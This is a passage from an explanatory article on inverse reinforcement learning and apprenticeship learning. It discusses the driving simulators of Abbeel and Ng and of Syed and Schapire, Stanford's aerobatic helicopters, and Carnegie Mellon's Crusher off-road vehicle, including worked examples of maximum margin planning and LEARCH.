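The nasty styles show that the method copies bad driving as well as good. After two minutes of demonstration by someone ramming other cars, it produces a car that rams other cars. Abbeel and Ng intended this, because if the method could produce only sensible driving, the good sense might have come from something other than the demonstration. The result is less reassuring for anyone who wants a machine to learn what people value from tired or careless drivers, because the machine might copy their mistakes too.

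Syed and Schapire made this objection precise. The guarantee works in both directions, so the apprentice does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". They built a similar simulator with three features, for speed, collisions and leaving the road, each defined so that a higher value was always better. They then compared the 2004 algorithm with their own, which assumed that no feature had a negative weight and looked for the policy that beat the expert by the most under the least favourable weights.

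The bad expert drove slowly, tried to hit cars and tried to leave the road. It had 2.23 collisions per second and left the road 8 times per second. The 2004 algorithm reproduced both figures exactly. The new algorithm drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. A second expert drove fast, did not care about collisions and had 1.1 of them per second. The 2004 algorithm copied that rate, and the new one cut it to 0.5.

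The new algorithm did better because the engineers had specified that crashing is bad. Syed and Schapire also ran it with no demonstration and reported the same results as with the bad expert: medium speed, no collisions, and no driving off the road. The good behaviour in that run came entirely from the list of features. Syed and Schapire added that an engineer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad should include it twice, once as good and once as bad, but if every feature is included this way, the new algorithm mimics the expert again.

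### How much depends on the feature list

Even a correct list of features may not be enough if the features are on the wrong scale. Neu and Szepesvári (2012) argued in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* that the 2004 guarantee implicitly assumes the right scale is known. The nice driver's demonstration had no collisions, and the learned policy was in collision about 0.01% of the time. That small difference matters a great deal if a driver considers a moment of collision 10,000 times as bad as a moment in the right lane is good, and cares only about these two things. For that driver, the demonstration is worth 0.598 and the learned policy 0.604 − 1, or about −0.4. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the weights are about 10,000 times larger than it allows, and the permitted error grows with them.

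Neu and Szepesvári also tested the effect of slightly wrong features. They used a 10 by 10 grid with five features and measured how far the learned policy's choices were from the expert's. Adding random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum value raised the average error of the 2004 method from 0.047 to 0.247. The error of their own method, which adjusts the reward until the resulting policy agrees with the expert's recorded actions, rose from 0.005 to 0.016. Their method clearly had the lower error, but the exact ratio between the two means little because the older method's results varied a lot from run to run.

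A long list of features can also make learning harder. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) used a highway simulator with many irrelevant features. The 2004 method mispredicted 38.6% of a law-abiding expert's actions, hardly better than the 42.7% of a random policy. It drove at an average speed of 1.05, while the expert averaged 2.41. A method that built its own features from the list mispredicted 22.9% and drove at 2.31. The original guarantee allows for irrelevant features, whose true weight is zero, but the number of demonstrations it requires grows with every feature added.

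Sometimes a weighted sum cannot express what the driver wants, even with the right features. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun simulated a driver who goes as fast as possible but slows down near police cars. A weighted sum can reward speed and penalise being near the police, but that describes a driver who avoids the police at any speed. On the roads used for training, with features divided into discrete steps, earlier methods did almost as well as a new method that could represent the combination of speed and distance from the police. On new roads, the earlier methods did much worse. Levine and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen tasks that were hard for weighted sums, and expected the older methods to do about as well when a good set of features is already known.

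Abbeel and Ng were in a favourable position because they had designed both the simulator and the list of features. The simulator had no pedestrians, a fixed speed and no feature for lane changes. One of the experiment's designers acted as the teacher, and each driving style was a short instruction about lanes and collisions that the features could describe almost word for word. The algorithm also had to find a best policy in every round, which was practical because the researchers could solve a simplified version of their own simulator. On a real road, they would first have needed an accurate model of how cars and other drivers behave.

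In a footnote to the paper, Abbeel and Ng suggested that the true reward people maximise when driving is perhaps "our personal happiness". An algorithm needs that reward as a function of the states, and they offered no way to write one. Their experiment could show that two minutes of driving is enough to set the balance among 15 measurements, but not how to get from those measurements to happiness, as a harder case might require.

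Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) later applied the approach to a physical car. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, they used a few demonstrations to infer how much weight a robotic car should give to different factors in a parking lot. Lecture slides on the work of Abbeel and Ng list these factors as the curvature and smoothness of the path, the distance to obstacles, and alignment with the main directions of the lot. The researchers learned the weights in one lot and used them to plan routes in another, in styles that included nice, sloppy and happy to reverse. This was a harder test of the weights than the highway experiment, because they had to produce sensible driving on a map the teacher had not driven. However, the engineers had still chosen the factors, and the new map was another parking lot.

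## Flight tests: the Stanford aerobatic helicopters

Bad reward weights can make a real helicopter hit the ground, whereas on the simulated highway they could cause only a simulated crash. This risk affected how a Stanford group led by Andrew Ng used IRL when it taught model helicopters to fly aerobatics between 2006 and 2010. Neither of the group's two main systems flew with weights that came straight from an IRL algorithm. In the 2006 system, the engineers chose the reward weights by hand, using a pilot's flying as a guide. In the later system, an algorithm inferred the path the pilot was trying to fly, and the engineers chose the penalties for straying from it.

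The researchers fitted sensors to hobby helicopters about 1.35 metres long. Each helicopter had four controls. Two tilted it forwards, backwards or sideways, one turned the nose, and one set the angle of the main rotor blades and therefore the thrust. The blade angle could be negative, so the helicopter could still push itself upwards when upside down.

### The 2006 system: 24 features and a pilot for comparison

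Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, reported the first computer-controlled flights of four manoeuvres on a real helicopter. In a flip, the helicopter turns head over heels on the spot, and in a roll it does the same sideways. In a tail-in funnel, it flies sideways in a fast circle with its tail towards the centre, leaning so steeply that its body traces the shape of a funnel. A nose-in funnel is the same, but with the nose towards the centre. The videos on Stanford University's project page are dated November 2006.

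The system needed a reward function and a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls. The engineers wrote the model's equations and estimated their parameters from recorded flights. Five minutes of flight data were enough for flips and rolls. During those five minutes, the pilot moved each control back and forth at different speeds. He kept the helicopter upright because the sensors worked less well upside down.

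The reward was a sum of penalties:

R = −(q₁e₁² + q₂e₂² + … + q₂₄e₂₄²)

The 24 squared terms are the features, and each q is a weight. Some of the e's measure how far the helicopter is from a target in position, speed, orientation or rate of turn. Others measure how large the control inputs are, how much they have changed since the previous step, and how much error has built up over time.

The engineers also wrote the target trajectory, which for a flip had the helicopter rotating around a fixed point. This is physically impossible because a helicopter standing on its nose or tail has no upward thrust and must fall a little before it can recover. Since the helicopter could never match its target, the weights determined which errors it allowed, and poorly chosen weights could make it fly badly or crash.

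This is the kind of problem IRL should solve. The engineers had a list of features but did not know the right trade-off between them, and they had an expert who could demonstrate it. They recorded a pilot's flight and applied Abbeel and Ng's 2004 feature-matching algorithm, but Abbeel and colleagues found that the weights it produced from round to round were often unsafe to fly.

The algorithm's guarantee does not rule this out, because it ensures only that the final list contains one good policy. In the lorry example, the first guess was that the driver enjoyed tailgating. Testing that guess with a simulated car does no damage, but testing an equivalent one in flight could destroy a helicopter.

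The engineers therefore chose the weights themselves, "following the philosophy, but not the strict formulation" of the algorithm. They needed only a few rounds of comparing the helicopter's flying with the pilot's and adjusting the weights of the features that differed most. For example, if the helicopter held its position more tightly than the pilot but moved its controls much more, they could increase the penalty on control movements.

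For the flip, the engineers spent about an hour setting the weights by hand until the helicopter could flip indefinitely in a simulator. The real helicopter oscillated, which it had not done in the pilot's flips, so they increased the penalty on changes in the control inputs. That gave them the final controller, and they used the same weights for the roll. The paper reports no other use of the pilot's flying in setting the flip's weights.

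Some of the penalties also have little to do with what the pilot wanted. The engineers first penalised changes in the inputs because their controllers were switching rapidly between high and low values. This suited the funnels, but flips need some fast changes, so for flips and rolls they first planned a sequence of inputs and then penalised only unplanned changes. They penalised accumulated orientation errors because wind and flaws in the flight model kept pushing the helicopter off target in the same direction. Without this penalty on heading, the funnels had heading errors of 20 to 40 degrees and the controllers often failed entirely. Penalising accumulated position errors brought no benefit, and increasing that penalty often made the helicopter unstable. This difference does not show that the pilot cared more about heading than position. The weights had to suit the helicopter, the flight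 model and the control method, so they cannot simply be read as a record of the pilot's priorities.

The best measured result was the tail-in funnel, in which the helicopter flew a circle with a 5-metre radius at 5.3 metres per second. Over twelve circuits, its root mean square error (a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors) was 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading. Expert pilots can maintain this accuracy for one or two circuits at most, according to the paper's estimate.

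This was an impressive piece of flying, but it was a favourable test for a computer. Abbeel and colleagues define a good funnel by its repeatability, meaning that the helicopter passes through the same points on every circuit. The engineers could also work out the target without a pilot. The thrust has to hold the helicopter up and pull it towards the centre, so the angle of lean θ follows from the speed v, the radius r and gravity g:

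tan θ = v² / (rg) = 5.3² / (5 × 9.8) ≈ 0.57

This gives a lean of about 30 degrees, but there is no such formula for a flip. Looking back in 2010, the group rated the funnels as expert-level and the flips and rolls as novice-level.

The 2006 paper says in its conclusion that the group used apprenticeship learning algorithms "to determine the reward function", but its earlier account of the method describes a smaller role for the algorithms. The engineers wrote the target, listed the features and set the weights, and the pilot's flight showed them which weights to change.

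### Inferring the path the pilot meant to fly

Recording the pilot's path can provide a better target, but a controller that follows a single demonstration can at best repeat it, including its mistakes, as Coates, Abbeel and Ng pointed out in 2007 in *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*. Their solution relied on the pilot making different mistakes each time he flew a manoeuvre, so that several attempts together may reveal a path he never quite flew.

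Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, developed this into a full method. A longer account followed in 2010 from Abbeel, Coates and Ng, in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*. The procedure goes as follows:

1. The pilot flies for 20 minutes, and the engineers use the data to build a rough flight model that will serve for every manoeuvre.
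2. The pilot demonstrates the new manoeuvre about ten times. The engineers keep the good attempts, typically about five.
3. An algorithm lines up these attempts in time and infers the path the pilot intended.
4. The engineers use the aligned attempts to correct the flight model for each moment of the manoeuvre.
5. They choose a reward function that penalises departures from the inferred path.
6. The computer works out a controller and flies the helicopter, replanning 20 times a second over the next two seconds.
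7. If the flight is not good enough, the engineers add its data to the flight model and return to step 6.

The whole process could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour.

Step 3 is the central step, and it requires more than simple averaging. Suppose the pilot flies two loops and reaches the top after three seconds in one and four seconds in the other. At the three-second mark, the helicopter is upside down in the first loop and still climbing in the second. The average of those two positions may lie on neither loop, and the average path may be one that no helicopter could fly.

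The algorithm instead treats each demonstration as an imperfect recording of a single hidden path. In slightly simplified form, the model is

y_j = z_τ(j) + d_j + noise

Here y_j is the helicopter's recorded state and control inputs at step j of a demonstration. The hidden path is z, and τ(j) is the point on it that the pilot had reached at that step. The term d_j accounts for the helicopter's slow drift out of position. Each demonstration has its own timing and drift, but all share the same hidden path.

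A second equation keeps the path physically realistic:

z_(t+1) = f(z_t) + b_t + noise

The function f is the rough flight model, which predicts the next state from the current one. The correction b_t accounts for the model's consistent errors at that point in the manoeuvre.

The algorithm holds the timing fixed and estimates the path that best explains all the demonstrations. It then holds that path fixed and finds the best timing for each demonstration, using a technique that speech researchers developed to match words spoken at different speeds. It repeats these two steps until the path and timings stop changing.

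The flight model needed correcting because it was sometimes badly wrong. Its predictions of vertical acceleration could be off by as much as three times the force of gravity. A helicopter stirs up the air around it, and the model did not keep track of that air. However, the same disturbance tends to occur at the same point in a manoeuvre, so once the demonstrations are aligned, the engineers can fit a separate model for each moment t. A measurement from time t′ counts with weight

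exp(−(t − t′)² / σ²)

where σ is usually between one and two seconds. If σ is one second, a measurement from one second away gets 37% of the full weight, and one from two seconds away gets about 2%. The result is an accurate model of how the helicopter behaves during this particular manoeuvre, but not necessarily anywhere else.

### What counted as a mistake

To infer the path the pilot meant to fly, the algorithm relies on the basic assumption that his errors are random and average out to zero. If the tops of five loops are at 28, 31, 30, 32 and 29 metres, it will put the intended top at around 30 metres. But if he lets every loop sag by two metres in the last quarter, the inferred path will sag too, because nothing in the recordings marks the sag as a mistake.

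Drift does not average out as easily as other errors. Even an expert finds it hard to keep a flipping helicopter in one place, and once it starts to wander, it may stay off to one side for some time. The model includes the drift term for this reason. For flips, rolls and a manoeuvre called the tic-toc, the researchers also told the algorithm that the helicopter should stay in place. The algorithm treats this advice as an extra, slightly unreliable observation of the intended path, because a perfectly stationary flip is impossible.

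Abbeel and colleagues gave more advice for the first of two airshows, each a long sequence of manoeuvres flown without a break. Loops, certain turns and the "knife-edge" should each stay in a vertical plane, and the "hurricane", a fast backward funnel, should stay in a horizontal plane. They compare this advice to what an instructor might tell a novice pilot.

In their 2007 abstract, Coates and colleagues wrote that their method could "take out known expert flaws". The flaws had to be known because the recordings, which show a helicopter wandering across the field during a series of flips, would look the same if the pilot had intended it to wander. The researchers recognized the wandering as a flaw because they knew what a good flip looks like and could ask the pilot. They reduced the misspecification by using knowledge that was not in the recordings.

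The algorithm inferred loops that were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, although nobody had specified that loops should be round. This is better evidence of inference than the loops' flatness when seen from above, which the advice had encouraged.

### Results in the air

The tic-toc is the clearest success. The helicopter points its tail at the ground and rocks quickly backwards and forwards, like an upside-down pendulum. Its angle, thrust and movement affect one another in complicated ways, which makes it very hard to write down a path that it can fly. The engineers tried many times, and every attempt failed in flight. With the path inferred from demonstrations, the helicopter flew the tic-toc on its first attempt.

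In rolls, the helicopter's position varied with a standard deviation of about 4.6 metres under the 2006 system, which used a hand-written target. The new system cut this to about 2.3 metres and used less thrust. The improvement cannot be attributed to the inferred path alone, because the new system also had flight models fitted to each moment of the manoeuvre, while the old one used a single model throughout. Coates and colleagues compared the two complete systems and did not report a test that changed only the target.

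In the first airshow, the helicopter's position error was 3.29 metres on its initial autonomous attempt. The error fell to 1.75 metres after the engineers added data from the helicopter's own flights to the flight model. They usually didn't infer the target again with the improved model, because that would have taken several minutes between flights. A better model of the helicopter therefore cut the error by almost half without any new information about what the pilot wanted.

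Replanning helped when the wind blew the helicopter off course. On a calm day, it completed the second airshow whether it used a two-second planning horizon, a one-second horizon, or no replanning, though the total penalty was higher with the shorter horizons. In winds of about 20 miles per hour, replanning allowed it to complete manoeuvres that it could not otherwise have flown. During one tic-toc, the wind pushed it so far that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back. Simulations suggested that a five-second horizon would have been ideal, but the computer was not fast enough. Within a two-second horizon, the helicopter could usually get about 80% of the way back to its path, and a precomputed estimate of future penalties covered the rest of the flight.

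The choice of penalty weights mattered much less than in 2006. Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked well, probably because the helicopter could fly very close to the inferred path. When it stays close to its target on every measure, it rarely has to give up accuracy on one to gain it on another. The later system therefore succeeded partly by avoiding the trade-off problem that IRL was meant to solve.

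The pilot, Garett Oku, agreed that the computer had flown better than he could in his demonstrations. His agreement is stronger evidence than ordinary praise because the algorithm was designed to infer his intentions, and he was well placed to notice if the inferred path differed badly from them. But experts in aerobatics share standards, such as preferring a round loop to a lopsided one, so his approval doesn't show whether the algorithm had inferred his personal aims or only matched the standards of the sport.

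In September 2008, The Register's *Boffins produce aerobatic copycat-copter pilotware* objected to the university's story of helicopters that teach themselves by watching. It suggested "human pilot programs computer autopilot using sensor-equipped helicopter" instead. This is fairer to the people involved, but it leaves out the most interesting part of the work, which is that the pilot neither wrote down nor flew the final path. In that respect, the method did more than play back a recording.

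### Landing without engine power

When a helicopter's engine fails, a skilled pilot can still land it by auto-rotation. As the helicopter descends, air flowing up through the blades keeps the rotor turning. Near the ground, the pilot pitches the nose up to slow the helicopter, then uses the energy left in the rotor to settle gently. The Stanford group was the first to have a computer do this. The computer made 25 landings with the engine idling and disconnected from the rotor, and none caused damage.

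The engineers divided the landing into three phases and set a target for each. For the glide, they used typical values from the pilot's flights: a rotor speed of 1,150 revolutions per minute, a forward speed of 8 metres per second and a downward speed of 5 metres per second. At 9 metres above the ground, the helicopter began the flare to slow down. At half a metre, it switched to holding itself level and still while the rotor slowed and it sank to the ground.

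The flare needed a full path. Instead of using the path-inference algorithm, the engineers slowed down the pilot's best demonstration so that the helicopter would end with no forward speed. Abbeel and colleagues explain in an endnote to their 2010 paper why they did not copy him exactly. The pilot could judge height better than the helicopter's sensors could measure it, so he preferred to come in fast and pull back at just the right moment to turn forward speed into rotor speed. The helicopter could measure rotor speed better than he could and hold it accurately on the way down. It therefore needed less forward speed in reserve, and a slower flare was safer.

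This small change shows the difference between a path and the reason for it. The pilot and the engineers both wanted the helicopter to land without damage. His fast approach was a good way to do this for someone with his eyesight and timing, but not the best way for the helicopter. A machine that had learned the aim, and had data on the accuracy of its sensors, could in principle have computed the slower approach itself. The Stanford system had only a path to follow, so the engineers had to work out the slower approach for it.

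### Chaos

The group's most difficult manoeuvre was chaos, in which the helicopter flips over and over on the spot while spinning fast about its vertical axis. In a proper chaos the helicopter's orientation keeps changing without repeating itself, but human pilots usually fall into a rhythm. The computer flew a chaos from demonstrations of ordinary flips alone.

Most of what was new here came from the engineers rather than from the kind of generalisation that a learned reward should make possible. Their usual controller could not handle the fast spin, so they redesigned it to control the tilt of the rotor regardless of which way the nose was pointing. They also removed the nose's direction from the penalties. They then set the helicopter to spin at a constant 320 degrees per second while it followed the flips it had learned. At that speed it turns 16 degrees between commands, so they added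 a correction for the turn.

The result shows that engineers can reuse a learned path in a new manoeuvre, but not that the system had learned what makes a good chaos. The engineers themselves defined chaos as flips plus a spin and chose the speed of the spin. They proposed a similar approach for new missions, in which the helicopter would learn a library of short manoeuvres and a separate planner would put them in order. The pilot would not have to demonstrate every possible mission, but someone would still have to specify each mission's goal.

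### A path or a reward function?

The researchers gave two descriptions of what their later system had learned. The 2010 paper contrasts the method with IRL, which it describes as extracting a reward function "rather than a trajectory" from demonstrations. Yet its section on the method is titled "Learning a Reward Function from Multiple Demonstrations". The 2007 abstract instead contrasts IRL, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with this method, where a trajectory defines the reward.

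The mathematics gives both descriptions some support. Take a single measurement, the helicopter's height h, and let h* be the inferred height at that moment. With a penalty weight of q, the reward for height is

−q(h − h*)² = −qh² + 2qh*h − qh*²

The last term is the same whatever the helicopter does, so it can be ignored. The rest is a weighted sum of two features, h² and h, with weights −q and 2qh*. The engineers chose q, and the algorithm inferred h*. In this sense the algorithm did learn part of a reward function, and the section's title is accurate.

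But the reward learned for the helicopter uses targets that change from moment to moment, whereas Abbeel and Ng's highway driver had 15 weights that applied throughout the drive. One minute of flying at 20 steps per second requires 1,200 target heights, plus targets for speed, orientation and everything else. A reward with that many free numbers can describe almost any path a helicopter could fly. It can reproduce a loop very well, but it contains no general rule about what makes a loop good.

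The two systems divided the work between people and algorithms as follows:

| Part of the system | 2006 system | Later aerobatic system |
|---|---|---|
| Target path | Written by engineers | Inferred from selected demonstrations, with advice |
| Penalty weights | Set by engineers, who compared the flying with the pilot's | Chosen by engineers, and a wide range worked |
| Form of the flight model | Written by engineers | Written by engineers |
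| Numbers in the flight model | Estimated from flight data | Estimated from flight data for each moment of the manoeuvre |
| Assumptions about the pilot's errors | None built in | Random errors and slow drift, specified by engineers |

Russell and Saul took the stronger view in *Technical Perspective* that the work is an example of IRL. There is a good case for this, because the helicopter carried out the pilot's intention better than he could himself. That goes beyond matching his behaviour, and it suggests that a machine learning from people can do more than copy their mistakes. The tic-toc strengthens the case, because the engineers had tried to write the path themselves and failed.

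However, the pilot's intention was a single path for a single manoeuvre. Pilots agree on what a good flip or loop looks like, and the researchers used that agreement to choose the best demonstrations, correct the drift and judge the results. When people disagree about what a good outcome is, nobody can give this kind of advice without taking a side.

A learned path is also a poor guide when circumstances change. Suppose a tree stands where the bottom of the loop should be. A pilot might fly a smaller loop, start higher or give up the manoeuvre, depending on how much he cares about the display, the helicopter and the people watching. The learned reward penalises all three choices for leaving the path and has no term for the tree. The researchers did not need one, because they flew over an open field and the computer had control only while a safety pilot held a switch on the transmitter.

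## Field trials: vehicles on rough terrain

A learned path was enough for the Stanford helicopters because nothing stood in the way. A vehicle on rough terrain has to get past trees, bushes and ditches, and a path recorded at one site doesn't work at another. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University instead used demonstrations to learn how strongly a vehicle should avoid different kinds of ground. They tested the results on Crusher, a six-wheeled driverless vehicle that could cross ditches and boulders and push through dense vegetation. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored the project.

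### The cost of a bush

Crusher's planning software divides a map into small squares, assigns each one a cost, and looks for the route with the lowest total. Early outdoor robots used only two values, passable and impassable. In *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) explain that this fails on rough ground because treating every bush as an obstacle makes a robot too cautious, while treating bushes as clear ground makes it too reckless.

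Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2011), in *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning*, rank terrain in an order few drivers would dispute, with short grass best, then tall grass, then bushes, then trees. A planner also needs a number for how much worse each one is. If the penalty for a metre of bush is twice that for a metre of grass, Crusher will drive through the bush rather than go three metres out of its way. If the penalty is ten times as high, Crusher will take the detour.

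Other ways of setting the costs raise the same question. Engineers can estimate the chance that the vehicle will get stuck on a patch of ground, but they must still decide how long a detour is worth taking to avoid a small risk. They can train a classifier to label the ground as grass, bush or rock, but someone must still choose a cost for each label. In practice, engineers tuned the costs by hand, which was slow because each square may have dozens of measured features, many with no obvious link to cost. Silver and colleagues ask, for example, whether a blue tint makes a patch of ground more dangerous or less.

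People who cannot put numbers on these trade-offs can still drive well, but copying their choices directly did not work. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) trained a classifier to predict an expert's next step across a map. It was typically right 70% to 85% of the time, but its routes matched the expert's poorly. Errors add up over a long route. If they are independent, a classifier that is right 85% of the time has about a 20% chance of getting ten steps in a row right.

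### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff and colleagues learned the costs instead and left the route to the planner. Without its refinements, their method works as follows:

1. An expert marks a route between two points on a map.
2. The planner finds the cheapest route between the same points under the current costs.
3. The algorithm raises the cost of any feature that the planner's route crosses more of, and lowers the cost of any feature that the expert's route crosses more of.
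4. It returns to step 2, and stops when the costs settle.

As a formula, step 3 is

w_new = w + η(F_planner − F_expert)

where w holds the cost weights, each F holds the total of every feature along a route, and η sets the size of the correction.

Suppose a vehicle has to cross this grid from the bottom left to the bottom right, moving only between squares that share an edge.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
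|---|---|---|---|
| Top | grass | grass | grass |
| Middle | grass | bush | grass |
| Bottom | grass (start) | tree | grass (goal) |

The expert goes all the way round on grass, which takes seven squares. The vehicle could also go through the bush, using four squares of grass and one of bush, or through the tree, using two of grass and one of tree. All the costs start at 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the cost of grass stays at 1 and each correction is 3 points, though the full algorithm would also lower the cost of grass because the expert crossed more of it.

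| Round | Bush | Tree | Route through tree | Route through bush | Route on grass | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | tree |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | bush |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 | tree |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 | grass |

The planner's first route goes straight through the tree, so the algorithm raises the tree's cost. The next route goes through the bush, so the algorithm raises the bush's cost. After one more correction to the tree's cost, the planner takes the expert's route.

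The demonstration does not determine the final costs, though they look sensible. Any cost above 3 for the bush and above 5 for the tree would give the expert's route the lowest total cost. Costs of 100 for a bush and 6 for a tree would fit just as well, but would make the vehicle drive into trees to avoid bushes. Expert routes on other maps would narrow the range, and the method can combine examples from many maps.

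### The margin

In round 4 the expert's route wins by a single point, so a small error in the features could change the planner's choice. Ratliff and colleagues therefore require it to win by a margin, which grows with the difference between the two routes:

cost of expert's route ≤ cost of other route − loss of other route

The loss measures how far a route departs from the expert's, for example by counting the squares that the expert did not use. During training, the algorithm subtracts the loss from the costs before planning, so every wrong square appears to cost less. With a discount of 3 points per wrong square, the bush route in round 4 appears to cost 5 and the tree route 6, compared with 7 for the expert's route. The corrections continue until the bush costs 7 and the tree 10. Without the discount, the two alternative routes then cost 11 and 12, and the expert's route has the lowest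 cost by a clear margin.

The margin also rules out the trivial answer that every cost is zero, because the discount would then make any route with a wrong square beat the expert's. The algorithm favours small weights for the same reason that Abbeel and Ng limited the length of theirs.

But the bush's cost rose from 4 to 7 because the engineer asked for a wider margin, not because of any new information about the expert. Ratliff and colleagues aimed to mimic the expert's behaviour and did not claim to have found what the expert wants. They called their method "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function" (MDP stands for Markov decision process) and contrasted it with Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, which assumes that the expert acts almost optimally on some reward.

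### LEARCH

A weighted sum of features was sometimes too limited to produce useful costs. In one test on greyscale satellite images, the best weighted sum gave such similar costs everywhere that the planner took the shortest route. *Learning to Search*, by Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, describes a successor called LEARCH, which learned to reproduce the expert's behaviour on the same images within six rounds.

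LEARCH also compares the planner's route with the expert's. In each round, it labels the squares on the planner's route +1 and those on the expert's route −1, and fits a function R that predicts the label from the features. It then updates the cost of every square:

new cost = old cost × e^(ηR)

If ηR is 0.7 for trees, their cost roughly doubles each round and reaches about 1,100 times its starting value after ten. This lets a few kinds of ground reach very high costs while the rest stay low. The costs also remain above zero, as many planners require.

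The function R can be more complex than a weighted sum. In the satellite work, the researchers got the best results from mostly linear functions with a few simple decision trees, which the algorithm built from the data and added as new features. Ratliff and colleagues noted that engineers often write cost functions similarly, as a simple formula with a few special cases. LEARCH can therefore combine measurements in ways that nobody specified, but it cannot use anything the engineers chose not to measure.

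### Maps from satellite images

Crusher used two sources of costs. One was a map that the team prepared before each trip from satellite or aerial images and laser scans taken from the air. To demonstrate good driving, an expert drew routes on a picture of the site. (Silver and Bagnell, in *Solving Real Problems on a Real System*, a project web page, describe the examples as remote-controlled driving, but the papers describe drawn routes.)

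*High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) reported more than 300 kilometres of autonomous driving, although the abstract in the conference proceedings gives 150. By the end of 2008, Crusher had driven more than 600 kilometres with LEARCH maps in tests monitored by the sponsor. The courses were up to 20 kilometres long and were at sites across the United States with very different terrain.

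The team compared the learned maps with maps they had made by hand using the method in *Experimental Analysis of Overhead Data Processing To Support Long Range Navigation* (Silver, Sofman and colleagues, 2006). In this method, a classifier sorted the ground into types, and an engineer chose how strongly the planner should avoid each type. At one site of about 60 square kilometres, a team member who had not worked on either map drew a set of test routes. The planner's average departure from these routes was 0.551 with the learned map and 0.675 with the hand-made one, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The learned map predicted this person's routes better, but the planner still often chose differently.

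Crusher also drove two courses with each kind of map. As it drove, its onboard system measured the cost of the ground it was crossing.

| Course | Map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1 | Hand-made | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2 | Learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
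| 2 | Hand-made | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2 | None | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove 2% to 3% further, but its total cost was 23% lower on the first course and 15% lower on the second. Engineers had hand-tuned the onboard cost function, so the learned maps did better by the engineers' own standard of safe ground. The evidence comes from only two courses, each driven once per map. Silver and colleagues treated every stretch between waypoints as a separate trial and found that the improvement was significant at the 5% level for average cost and at the 10% level for speed.

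The learned maps also saved time. Preparing a hand-made map took one or two days, while drawing example routes took one or two hours. In a timed test on a 2-square-kilometre site, an expert spent 60 minutes making the map by hand and 12 minutes drawing routes. The learned map again matched the test routes better, with a loss of 0.43, compared with 0.56 for the hand-made map.

This test included a third map, for which the algorithm had to set costs for the engineers' own ground types instead of using the full set of features. That map's loss was 0.52. The algorithm was therefore better than the engineer at choosing the weights, but most of the improvement came from using the full set of features, because the engineers' categories had discarded useful information. In a task with less convenient raw data, an engineer might have no better option than a short list of categories.

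### Costs from the vehicle's own sensors

Crusher also derived costs from its six laser scanners and four sets of cameras. Software turned their readings into features such as an object's height, its density at wheel level, and whether it seemed solid. Abbeel and Ng's simulated highway provided the exact distance to the next car, whereas Crusher's readings of a bush changed as the vehicle approached it. The detailed features reached only 20 metres ahead, while the next waypoint could be a kilometre away.

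Silver and colleagues dealt with this by dividing each demonstration into moments. At each moment, the algorithm plans a route using only what the sensors had recorded by then, and compares it with what the driver did next. It searches for a single cost function that works for the whole drive.

Three operators gave the demonstrations, driving Crusher by remote control in different places and weather over several months. The final training set contained less than an hour of driving over less than 3 kilometres. The team had spent hundreds of hours over more than three years on the hand-tuned cost function. They recorded 145 changes to its structure and more than 300 to its parameters.

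This comparison leaves out the time that researchers spent developing the learning algorithm, and both cost functions relied on features that engineers had designed. But learning still saves time, and it does so again whenever engineers improve the software that interprets the sensors, because they can reprocess the recorded drives and learn new costs without new drives. If Crusher performs badly on a new kind of terrain, a few more minutes of demonstration may be enough to correct it.

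In the largest set of trials, Crusher drove 295 stretches between waypoints with the hand-tuned costs and with each of three learned versions, covering more than 150 kilometres in total. The table shows some of the 2010 paper's results.

| Cost function | Average speed (m/s) | Average turning rate (degrees/s) | Safety stops per 100 stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 | 6.56 | 2.7 |
| Learned with the long-range planner | 3.34 | 4.96 | 5.4 |
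| Learned with the short-range planner | 3.28 | 5.93 | 3.4 |
| Learned with the short-range planner and adjusted examples | 3.39 | 5.08 | 3.0 |

The first two learned versions differ because Crusher has two planners. A long-range planner draws a route to the goal without considering how the vehicle turns, and a short-range planner chooses among movements the vehicle can make. When the researchers used the long-range planner during learning, the learned costs were too low for the short-range planner to avoid obstacles reliably, and the rate of safety stops doubled. For the last version, they replaced the drivers' exact paths with similar movements that the short-range planner could produce.

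LEARCH searches for the costs that make a particular planner reproduce the driving, so anyone who installed a different planner would have to learn the costs again. The driver's dislike of trees presumably does not depend on the planner. The learned costs are therefore good settings for Crusher but a poor record of how much the driver dislikes trees.

The last version drove faster and turned less than the hand-tuned one, and its rate of safety stops was not significantly different. However, the rates correspond to only about 9 stops for the learned version and 8 for the hand-tuned one (the earlier paper gives 10 and 8), so the trials could easily have missed a modest difference in safety. They support the more limited conclusion that an hour of driving produced a cost function roughly as good as one that had taken years to tune.

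### Drivers who make mistakes

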